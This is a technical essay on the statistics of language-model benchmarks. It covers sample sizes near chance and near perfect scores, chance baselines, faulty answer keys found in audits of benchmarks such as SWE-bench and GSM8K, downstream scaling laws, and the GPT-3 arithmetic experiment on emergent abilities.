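As a model's gain d gets smaller, the number of items needed grows faster on a four-option test than on a test where guessing scores nothing. If guessing scores nothing, one right answer is enough evidence, so a model half as able needs twice as many items. On a four-option test, the evaluator has to detect a surplus of right answers beyond those expected from guessing. With n items, the expected surplus is nd, while the number of lucky guesses varies by about √(n g(1 − g)), where g is the chance of guessing correctly. Doubling the number of items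 doubles the surplus but increases the scatter by only 41%, so halving d takes four times as many items. With 1,000 items and a gain of 0.1 percentage points, the surplus is one right answer, and guessing alone scatters the total by about 14. With 1.16 million items, the surplus is 1,160 and the scatter is 466, which is just enough to detect the gain.

Simulations by Pink and colleagues show the same square law around a pass mark. For a candidate whose k is 25 points below the mark, a test needs 17 items to have a 95% chance of giving the right decision. For a candidate 5 points below, a fifth of that distance, the test needs 402 items, about 24 times as many.

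Rearranging the formula gives the smallest gain that an existing test can detect. With 100 four-option items, that gain is about 11 percentage points, so accuracy can appear to stay at 25% while the share of items known rises from zero to 14%. With MMLU's 14,042 questions, the limit would be 0.9 points if the questions were independent, equivalent to knowing 1.2% of the items. For very short tests, calculating the binomial probability directly is safer. *See, Hear, or Feel*, a study of a brain–computer interface with four choices, counted 8 right out of 18 as significant at the 5% level. Guessing gives at least 8 right answers 5.7% of the time, so the threshold should have been 9.

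Showing that one weak model beats another takes more items, because both scores have sampling error. Near 25% accuracy, the two-sided comparison from the first section needs about 2.9/d² items per model, or 29,000 for a difference of 1 point. Giving both models the same items reduces this number only slightly, since two models that guess independently rarely guess the same items correctly.

### Lowering the chance level

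More options make lucky guesses rarer. To detect that a model knows 1% of the items, a test needs about 62,000 items with two options, 21,000 with four, 7,000 with ten and fewer than 1,000 with a hundred. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, built a hundred-option test in which a model has to find the one incorrect sentence among a hundred Korean ones. Spelling suits this design because correct sentences are easy to collect. Ninety-nine plausible wrong answers to a physics question would be much harder to write. If extra options also lower k, as they seem to for Laya, the number of items needed falls by less.

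Another approach keeps the four options but presents them in several orders. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test of vision-language models, counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. A model that guesses afresh each time passes a four-option item with probability (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. At that chance level, about 500 items are enough to detect that a model knows 1% of them. Each item takes four answers, so the test needs about 2,000 answers, compared with 21,000 when each item is asked once.

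However, language models may not guess independently in each rotation. A model that always picks the option with a certain wording will pass a quarter of the items by luck, while a model that always picks the first option will pass none. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) also recommends requiring consistent answers across shuffled orders, because a cheap model set to guess at random looked like excellent value for money on two multiple-choice tests.

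### When the chance level is not one over the number of options

All these numbers are valid only if the evaluator knows the chance level, which takes some care to calculate even for uniform guessing. If half of a test's items have two options and half have eight, guessing earns 31%, the average of 50% and 12.5%. Dividing one by the average number of options gives 20%, which is too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) uses the correct method, averaging the guessing probability over questions. Two small models scored 21.9% and 31.0% on its multiple-choice questions, neither significantly above guessing.

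Models also don't guess uniformly. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases in which language models said they were choosing at random between two options. Random choice would give 50% on its measure, but the results for twelve models on five datasets ranged from 35% to 100%. Low values indicate a preference for a position, and high values indicate a preference for one of the targets being compared.

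A model's preference for one answer position changes the chance level only if the answer key is unbalanced. A model that always picks A scores 25% if A is correct on a quarter of the items and 30% if it is correct on 30%. *TUBench* (2024) therefore reports the score for always choosing the most common answer as well as the score for random guessing. If a model has some ability, the position of the correct option can also affect its accuracy. Khan and colleagues found Laya 6 to 8 points more accurate on two of their question sets when the correct option came first than when it came last. This result comes from a trend test they added after seeing the data, and the test they had planned found an effect in only one of six cases. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* reports a much larger effect, with Llama2-13B falling below chance on MMLU after the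 options were reordered.

Many evaluations of small models calculate the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, rather than asking for a letter, and take the most probable option as its answer. Longer texts are less probable because they contain more words, so evaluators often normalise for length. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, divides by the number of characters. With or without normalisation, the rule favours some lengths over others. If correct options tend to be longer than wrong ones, a model with no ability scores above 25% under a rule that favours long options and below 25% under one that favours short options.

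The wording of the options can also give answers away. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) measures this by having models score the options without seeing the question. If the wording gives nothing away, accuracy should be close to chance. Higher accuracy does not prove that models rely on these cues when they can see the question. To check for such reliance, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built 820 questions from datasets on which models do well with the options alone, and they found none in 12 language models. A weak model that gets little from the question may still rely on these cues.

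Accuracy can also start below chance, either because small models fail to answer in the required format or because a wrong option is attractive. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) discusses BLiMP, a test in which a model chooses between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Models that follow word order where the grammar depends on sentence structure can score near 0% on some parts, and for them a rise to 50% is progress. Some models averaged near 50% without guessing, because they scored 0% on certain parts and 100% on others.

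*ArchitectureIQ* has an example in the other direction. Ren and colleagues made pairs of questions with the same candidate set-ups but different datasets, chosen so that the right answer changed with the dataset. Language models got 46% to 50% of these questions right, well above the benchmark's 33% chance level. But a model that ignores the dataset and gives the same answer to both questions in a pair gets exactly half of them right, if that answer is correct for one of the two datasets, so a model must score above 50% to show the skill these pairs test.

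More items make a wrong baseline more misleading. If cues in the wording lift a model with no ability to 27% on a four-option test, its 95% interval on 100 items runs from about 18% to 36%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. On 10,000 items the interval runs from 26.1% to 27.9%, which excludes 25%, so the model appears to have a small ability. The evaluator can correct this by measuring the baseline, but estimating it from a separate set of items of the same size doubles the number needed for each measurement.

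Choosing the best of several prompts also raises the baseline, but this effect shrinks with more items. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best prompt's score with the expected best score of equally many random guessers. For ten prompts and four-option items, this stronger baseline is about 32% with 100 items and 25.7% with 10,000, compared with the ordinary 25%. They tested six models on 16 BIG-bench tasks, and more than 20% of the results that beat the ordinary baseline failed to beat the stronger one.

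### Fitting a smooth curve above the chance level

Apple researchers measured the baseline in a large study of how accuracy grows with training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that a simple law describes the results:

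−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants fitted to each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%. On multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy after correcting for guessing, so it corresponds to k. To find the chance level when options are scored by normalised probability, they trained ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and averaged their scores.

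| Benchmark | One over the number of options | Average of ten very small models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 29.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25% | 21.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 25% | 30.4% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 25% | 25.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 53% |

The differences are large compared with the gains being measured near chance. An analyst who assumed a 25% baseline on ARC-Easy would estimate that these tiny models answer 5.5% of the questions correctly without guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a model that scores 25% has already risen 3.5 points above its true starting level. The baseline there is probably low because the test's designers kept only questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong, and tiny language models are likely to choose the same wrong options.

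A weakness of this method is that a very small model may have a little real ability, which the correction then subtracts from every larger model's score. Scoring the options without the question is a useful check, because it shows how much of the baseline comes from the wording of the options alone.

With this correction, the law predicted the accuracy of larger models well. The researchers fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. A more flexible formula that allows a bend in the curve had an average error of 2.5 points. This is good evidence that accuracy on these benchmarks grows smoothly once it is clearly above chance.

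The fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it is not evidence about the onset of an ability. Krajewski and colleagues explain that lower scores varied more and disturbed the fit. On 1,000 four-option items, the accuracy of a model 5 points above chance has a standard error of 1.4 points, or 29% of its margin over chance. At 1 point above chance, the standard error is larger than the margin. A model that happens to score below chance gets a negative Q, which has no logarithm.

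An invented example shows how much of a curve this rule removes. Let α be 0.2, and let a model at some reference budget know half of the items on a four-option test. The law then gives these values for smaller budgets:

| Compute relative to the reference | Share of items known | Accuracy | Items needed to show a gain above 25% | Items needed when guessing scores nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 17.5% | 38.1% | 70 | 16 |
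| 1/1,000 | 6.3% | 29.7% | 510 | 50 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.3% | 25.9% | 13,000 | 240 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.1% | 25.1% | 2.2 million | 3,100 |

The 5-point rule discards the last three rows. If models actually learned nothing below 1/1,000 of the reference budget, the remaining data would look the same, and the law would fit them just as well. To determine whether the discarded models follow the law or learned nothing, an evaluator would have to test them on 13,000 four-option items or a few hundred free-answer ones.

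The rule also lets chance decide which runs enter the fit. A run with a true gain of 4 points stays in if it scores high by luck and drops out if it scores low, so the runs just above the cutoff overstate accuracy on average. On free-answer tests, the rule discards good data, since a score of 3% on 1,000 items means 30 real successes and a standard error of only 18% of the score. Krajewski and colleagues relaxed the rule for the more flexible formula, using every run above chance because this helped to locate the bottom of the curve. On LBPP, a programming test on which all their models scored low, they lowered the cutoff to 2 points. They also caution that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

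### How wrong options affect accuracy

Multiple-choice scores near chance are erratic partly because of sampling error, but also because whether a model gets an item right depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a four-option item on which the correct option has a probability of 40%. The model is right if the other 60% is spread evenly over the wrong options, but wrong if one of them has more than 40%.

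The paper, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how closely scores on individual items tracked training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the probability of the correct text had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of items. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, which makes each score also depend on the wrong options. It fell further when they replaced the probabilities with right-or-wrong marks. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

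Adding items removes part of this variation, because errors on items where a model's probability moves towards a wrong option are partly offset by successes on items where it moves away from one. But the model's true accuracy on that kind of item still depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. For example, two models might both give the correct option a probability of 40% on every item. The first always spreads the rest evenly and scores 100%. The second puts the rest on a single wrong option in half of the items and scores 50%. A test with a million items would measure both scores almost perfectly, but it wouldn't show that both models give the correct answers the same probability.

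Later work has shown that average accuracy is more predictable than these item-by-item results might suggest. Krajewski and colleagues' law predicts the average over a whole benchmark, where the erratic behaviour of single items largely disappears, at least above their 5-point cutoff. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, fitted another smooth law to HellaSwag accuracy, using the log-odds of a right answer. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) instead forecasts log-probabilities, because they tend to scale more smoothly, and then checks whether they predict accuracy. The link was often loose. Log-probabilities explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy on 15 of 24 psychological experiments and less on the other nine.

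A longer test may not smooth a jumpy accuracy curve near chance, because wrong options can cause real dips. If a medium-sized model has learned enough to tend to choose a particular kind of wrong answer, but not enough to reject it, its true accuracy is lower than that of a smaller model that guesses, and more items would confirm the dip.

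## Scores near 100%: rare errors and wrong answer keys

Near 100%, guessing hardly matters, and the arithmetic for rare successes applies to errors instead. If a model gets all n items right, its error rate could be as high as about 3/n. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on the UK AI Security Institute's network, so its failure rate there could be as high as 22%. As with a score of zero, a one-sided bound is better than the usual error bar.

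A model with a success probability of 99.5% makes half as many errors as one with 99.0%. A test needs about 4,700 items per model to tell them apart at a two-sided 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detection. On 1,000 items, the two models make about 5 and 10 errors, and the weaker one scores at least as high as the stronger one about one time in eight.

These numbers assume that the test marks every right answer as right. Small departures from this assumption matter little at the bottom of the scale, where a test that marks 3% of right answers wrong lowers an accuracy of 1% to 0.97%. At the top, the same fault lowers a good model's score by about 3 points, which may be several times the model's true error rate.

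### How wrong keys hold scores down

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-marked physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures into three kinds. In a model error, the question and its answer key are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the marking program marks its answer wrong, for example because the answer is in a different but equivalent mathematical form. In a benchmark error, the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or the key is wrong.

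Let w be the share of faulty items, p the success probability on sound ones, and h the chance that a model gets the mark on a faulty one. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − w)p + wh

If answers to faulty items are always marked wrong, h is zero and even a perfect model scores only 1 − w. With 3% wrong keys, true accuracies of 99.0% and 99.5% are measured as about 96.0% and 96.5%. The better model makes half as many real errors, but its measured error rate is only an eighth lower. Distinguishing the two models now takes about 24,000 items per model. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of models, with each model tested on a separate set of items.

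| True error rates | Measured accuracies with 3% wrong keys | Items per model, all keys right | Items per model, 3% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 89.2% and 93.1% | 550 | 830 |
| 4% and 2% | 93.1% and 95.1% | 1,100 | 2,300 |
| 2% and 1% | 95.1% and 96.0% | 2,300 | 7,100 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 96.0% and 96.5% | 4,700 | 24,000 |

When all keys are right, halving both error rates doubles the number of items needed to separate the two models. When some keys are wrong, the last halving more than triples that number, and for still better models the factor approaches four, as it does with lucky guesses near chance level. More items of the same quality will eventually separate the two models, but their scores will stay at 96.0% and 96.5%.

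Unlike lucky guesses, wrong keys affect every model on the same items, so their effects cancel when both models answer the same test. In the example, a same-items comparison needs about 4,800 items instead of 24,000, even if the models' own errors are unrelated. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), removing 140 suspect questions changed the average gap between two answering methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 points. The effects of ambiguous questions cancel less well, because one model may choose the keyed answer while the other doesn't. If each model has an independent 50% chance of being marked correct on the faulty 3% of items, the comparison needs about 9,800 items.

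### What audits of popular benchmarks found

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave every question to several leading models and checked by hand those that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. Here, a "faulty" question is one with either problem.

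| Benchmark | Questions in sample | Faulty | Share of models' errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| TabFact (facts in tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |

The counts are lower bounds, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the key. Subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% also doesn't give the highest score a model can get. On GSM8K, where 9% of the questions were faulty, that would put the ceiling at 91%, but the average model scored 97% before the cleaning. Its errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2 after the cleaning, so it had lost marks on only about 5 of the 27 faulty questions. On SVAMP, the average model's errors fell from 18.8 to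 4.3, so it had lost marks on about half of the 30 faulty questions. When models were marked correct on a faulty question, they had presumably guessed what the question-writer meant.

Making a benchmark larger does not lower its share of faulty questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), for which 14 experts re-checked questions from the exam, estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The experts found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. With 14,042 questions, the standard error for a model scoring 93% is about 0.2 points, while the faulty questions could be lowering its score by several points. Another 14,000 questions of the same quality would reduce the standard error but not the loss from faulty questions.

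SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden software tests. OpenAI audited the benchmark because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests demanded details that the task description did not specify, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

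That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The slowdown in scores just below this level looks like an effect of the test. However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description left out, and the model remembered it from the software's release notes, as its written reasoning showed. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Such models can pass a faulty task if they have seen its answer, so their scores can rise above 84% without any gain in ability.

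Estimates of the ceiling also depend on who does the audit. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, gives an earlier error estimate of 5–10%, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%. Three reviewers had approved every task before the benchmark's release.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks broken (34%), and a review led by AI agents found 200 (27%). If models failed every broken task, the highest possible score would be 66% by the first count and 73% by the second. The best model had reached 80.3%, so it must have passed many broken tasks. The engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests were too thin to reject incomplete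 solutions. If models passed all of those tasks but failed the other broken ones, the highest possible score would still be only about 75%. The best model must therefore also have passed some tasks with other faults, either from memory or by happening to choose the details that the tests required.

Very hard tests also contain errors, since few people can check the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Errors this common affect scores long before models approach 100%.

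### When the test causes the flattening and when the model does

A capability curve flattens near the top even if neither the test nor the model has reached a limit. Near 100%, the −log Q in Krajewski and colleagues' scaling law is almost equal to the error rate, so under the law, each tenfold increase in compute divides the error rate by the same factor. If that factor is two, errors fall from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%, and accuracy rises by 4 points, then 2, then 1, although the model is improving as steadily as before. If the error rate is plotted on a logarithmic scale instead, a model that follows the law gives a straight line, while faulty items make the line level off.

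Krajewski and colleagues tried to estimate the level from the curve itself. They added a constant E to their law,

−log Q = A / C^α + E

so that accuracy approaches e^(−E) instead of 100% as compute C grows. They fitted this to the smaller training runs and checked it on the larger ones. For seven of twelve benchmarks the fitted ceiling was 100%. It was 90.3% for PIQA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The first two are multiple-choice tests. If their ceilings are on the scale corrected for guessing, as in the main law, they correspond to ordinary accuracies of about 95% and 93%.

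The other two ceilings were 77.6% for Winogrande, a pronoun test, and 51% for WebQS, a set of factual questions. The researchers think both are probably wrong, because no model in the fit came close to a perfect score. But adding the ceiling cut the average forecasting error on WebQS from 1.7 points to 0.3. A formula with a wrong ceiling can evidently predict the next few models' scores well, so a good forecast does not confirm the ceiling. For GSM8K, the fitted ceiling was 100%, which is too high because the test certainly contains faulty questions. Faults that lower scores by a few points are hard to detect when models still make many other errors. Krajewski and colleagues advise comparing any fitted ceiling with the number of faulty items that people find.

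Reading the errors is a more reliable way to tell why scores flatten near 100% than fitting the curve, and it is quick because there are few errors to read. A model that scores 96% on 1,000 items has made 40 errors. The test is causing the flattening if most of them turn out to be wrong keys or marking faults, as on SVAMP, and the model is causing it if most are real mistakes. On Winograd, cleaning reduced the average number of errors only from 16.6 to 15.0, so most of the errors made by the models of early 2025 were real, and a better test would have shown much the same curve.

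When several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, this can suggest that the key is wrong, but confirming it requires reading the question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists top scores of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% and describes the benchmark as saturated. These scores differ by less than two questions, and each model misses about ten. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* looked for questions on which all seven of its runs chose the same answer and the key gave another. Two GPQA questions qualified. The researchers checked three suspect questions by hand. They found independent evidence that the key was wrong for one, judged another ambiguous, and found a duplicated option in the third.

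Strong models can agree on an answer that differs from the key even when the key is correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method to find questions on which strong models do worse than their ability would suggest. The method flagged 6 of 165 GPQA questions that the study treats as sound. On these, weak models seemed to guess, while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key can produce the same pattern, so only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the key or the models are wrong.

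### Correcting old items or adding new ones

To measure how often a model fails, correcting the answer key comes before adding items. Suppose a test has 1,000 items with 3% wrong keys, and a model's true accuracy is 99%. The model will fail about 40 items, and checking those 40 finds nearly all the wrong keys that lowered its score. Adding items from the same source can't remove these errors, however many are added. Even partial correction helps when comparing models tested on different items. Finding two thirds of the wrong keys, so that 1% remain, reduces the number of items needed in the example from 24,000 to about 11,000.

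Checking only the failures biases the result upwards, though, because it restores marks the model lost unfairly without removing those it gained unfairly. SWE-Bench Pro shows that unfairly gained marks can be common, so an auditor should also check a random sample of the items the model passed. Corrections can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels with those of the MMLU experts on 100 shared questions and found one disagreement, where an expert had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

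Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use patterns in models' answers to pick out suspect questions, so experts can audit a benchmark without reading thousands of questions. In a post on this work, the Stanford AI Lab counts 88 faulty questions in GSM8K. After the benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

Such a jump shows how much faults in a test can distort a ranking, but the new ranking is not necessarily reliable. On Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned sample of 274 GSM8K questions, 16 of the 24 models made between one and six errors. These models differ by at most five errors, which is never significant on the exact McNemar test, so the sample cannot rank them. The test is still too short after the answer keys are corrected, and new items are then worth adding.

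Adding new items is also better than correcting old ones if the only aim is to rank two models that answer the same questions. Wrong keys mostly cancel out in that comparison, and correcting all of them would reduce the 4,800 items needed in the example by about 100. If models have memorised the answers, correcting the old items doesn't help, and the replacements need to stay private. New items have few faults when a program can write the questions and compute the answers. Vendrow and colleagues found 9 faulty questions among 600 from three program-generated logic tests.

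New items can also target a suspected weakness instead of being sampled at random. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved a division problem correctly and then rounded the whole-number answer up by one. They generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, and the model made the same mistake on 20% of them. At that rate, 14 items give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, compared with 300 for an error that occurs on 1% of items. The 20% applies only to problems of this type, so it cannot replace the overall error rate, but it shows a real weakness that a score of 99% would have hidden.

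## The arithmetic experiment on GPT-3 models

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues brought test-set size into the debate about emergent abilities. They used program-generated arithmetic questions to check whether the smaller GPT-3 models really scored zero. They started from a simple mathematical model of how steady improvement could look like a jump.

### How a steady gain becomes a jump

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that can be a single digit, several digits or a word. Developers track its progress by its loss, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As models grow, the loss tends to fall smoothly along a power law,

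loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. If α is −0.5, for instance, a model with four times as many parameters has half the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues use this formula only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do.

Reversing the logarithm turns the loss into the probability of getting one token right:

q = exp(−(N/c)^α)

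This probability rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Under exact match, however, all L tokens of an answer must be right. If the model's errors on them are independent, then

accuracy ≈ q^L = exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

Krajewski and colleagues later fitted a law of the same shape to twelve benchmarks, with compute in place of parameters. Under the formula, accuracy on long answers stays very low until q is fairly high. Schaeffer and colleagues focus on long answers, but Miranda told an interviewer that the formula predicts a sharp rise even for a single token, because accuracy is an exponential function of the loss.

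### Five models on one test

Suppose five models of increasing size get each token right with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and every answer has five tokens.

| Probability of a correct token | Accuracy | Expected successes in 100 items | Expected successes in 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.032% | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 1 | 102 |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 8 | 778 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 33 | 3,277 |
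| 0.95 | 77% | 77 | 7,738 |

On 100 items, the smallest model scores zero 97% of the time and the next smallest 36% of the time. On a linear axis, the accuracy curve stays near zero for the first two models, rises slightly at the third and then climbs steeply. Adding more items doesn't by itself remove this jump. With 10,000 items the curve looks almost the same, because the difference between 0% and 0.032% is smaller than the thickness of the plotted line.

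On a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same height, the five points rise from the start. Accuracy grows 32-fold from the first model to the second, then 7.6-fold, 4.2-fold and 2.4-fold, so the gains on this axis are largest at the bottom. A logarithmic axis cannot show a score of zero, which the smallest model would usually get on the 100-item test, so plotting all five models usually requires the extra items.

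Berti and colleagues object that a logarithmic axis creates an illusion of smoothness, since accuracy still leaps from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest GPT-3 model. They are right about the leap, and in the five-model example, too, the last two steps add 25 and 45 percentage points. But the logarithmic plot is better for checking whether the accuracy of small models gives any warning of the leap, while the linear plot is better for seeing when a model becomes useful.

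More items also let an analyst estimate the token probability from accuracy, by taking the fifth root. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a token probability of up to 0.49, so a model that gets almost half of its tokens right can look as if it had no ability. After 0 out of 10,000, the limit is 0.20. For the second model, one success in 100 items puts the token probability between 0.19 and 0.56, which is too wide a range to be much use for a forecast. With 102 successes in 10,000, the range is 0.38 to 0.42, which is narrow enough to be useful.

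The example exaggerates how suddenly accuracy rises, because under a power law these five models would not be evenly spaced in size. The loss falls by a factor of 1.8 between the first two models and by a factor of 4.3 between the last two, so the last gap is about 2.6 times as wide as the first on a logarithmic size axis. On that axis, accuracy climbs about equally steeply over the last two steps.

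### What the experiment found

In March 2023, outside researchers had access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues tested them on two tasks, multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When answers of four or five digits were scored by exact match, accuracy followed the familiar pattern of staying flat as model size increased and then jumping.

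The researchers then generated additional test items. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as q^L predicts. They concluded that even exact-match accuracy improves in a "smooth, continuous, predictable manner" and qualitatively matches their mathematical model.

The paper does not state how many test items were added or give confidence intervals for the accuracies in its text or appendix. No code for the experiment seems to be public. When Berti and colleagues redrew the plots, they left out the standard deviations because the data were missing. Readers therefore can't calculate how confidently the small models' scores can be distinguished from zero or any other baseline, which is a weakness in an argument about sample size.

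Older results give some idea of how many items the experiment needed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested each arithmetic task on 2,000 random items. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) lists scores for four GPT-3 models without worked examples in the prompt. Its scores for the largest model equal those in the GPT-3 paper, so the items were presumably the same.

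| GPT-3 model | Two-digit multiplication | Four-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million) | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| DaVinci (175 billion) | 19.8% | 4.0% |

An accuracy of 0.1% on 2,000 four-digit addition items means about two right answers. A score of zero is compatible with a success probability of up to 0.15%, so the order of the three smaller models is unknown. Measuring such low accuracies well takes tens of thousands of items. Worked examples probably reduce the number needed, since a single one raised the largest model's accuracy from 4.0% to 14.0%.

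On multiplication, by contrast, every model already had dozens of right answers, so the small models' scores were hard to see more because of the linear axis than because of too few test items. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' view that small test sets are only the secondary cause of apparent jumps.

Their separate claim about the marking rule is that changing only the metric, while keeping the models' answers, can make a jump in performance disappear. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, and its expected value is roughly L(1 − q). For the five models above it would be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.25, an almost straight line. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly on this measure. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice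 answers. On tasks where LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice marking, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth. The researchers could also produce jumps in image-processing networks by choosing an all-or-nothing metric. Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all, because a model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 is one edit away from the right answer, 9724, but off by 7,000.

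### How many items exist, and what counts as chance

Four-digit addition has 81 million ordered pairs, far more than a test would need. Two-digit multiplication has only 8,100, formed from the 90 numbers between 10 and 99, and 6,610 of them have a four-digit product. Even these are not fully independent items, because a model that answers 37 × 48 correctly is likely to answer 48 × 37 correctly too.

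*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on all 8,100 pairs. Testing every pair removes sampling error from the choice of items, and the smallest possible score above zero is 0.012%. If a model always gives its most probable answer and gets every pair wrong, its accuracy on that prompt is exactly zero. To detect weaker ability, a researcher has to sample repeatedly from the model's possible answers, as Hu and colleagues later did.

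Whether a tiny score is "above chance" depends on the baseline, which Schaeffer and colleagues do not state for these tasks. Picking random digits would almost never give a correct five-digit answer, but a program that always answers 10,999, the most common sum of two four-digit numbers, would be right on average once in 9,000 items. Its accuracy would be 0.011%, compared with 0.032% for the smallest of the five models above. On 10,000 items, the program would get three or more right about 10% of the time, so the three correct answers expected from the smallest model would not be convincing evidence that it beats this baseline. A test would need about 30,000 items to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two.

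The constant answer does better for multiplication. Always answering 1,440 is right for 16 of the 8,100 pairs, or 0.2%. The original GPT-3 test drew its numbers from 0 to 99, and always answering 0 would score about 2% there. Ada's 2.2% and Babbage's 2.1% could therefore come entirely from items in which at least one number is 0. Schaeffer and colleagues may have used the same range. Berti and colleagues note that the multiplication plots include answers of length 1, and the product of two numbers from 10 to 99 always has at least three digits.

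A model can also get a few answers right by memorizing them. The GPT-3 researchers searched the training data for their three-digit addition problems and found 17 of the 2,000, or 0.8%. They rightly treated this as trivial for a model that got 80% of the problems right, but memorized answers could account for the whole score of a model that gets 0.5%. Researchers can remove matching problems from the test, but this would probably leave few small multiplication problems because they are so common in web text.

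Partial skill can also raise accuracy. A model that can estimate the first three digits of a five-digit sum and guesses the last two will be right about once in 100 items. That is far more often than a model that always gives the same answer, but the model has learned to estimate, not to add column by column. Bolton and colleagues found that the wrong answers of Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, were off by only 1.1% on average. A rise in accuracy from 0.01% to 1% on a logarithmic plot could show models learning to estimate, with exact calculation developing later and perhaps more suddenly.

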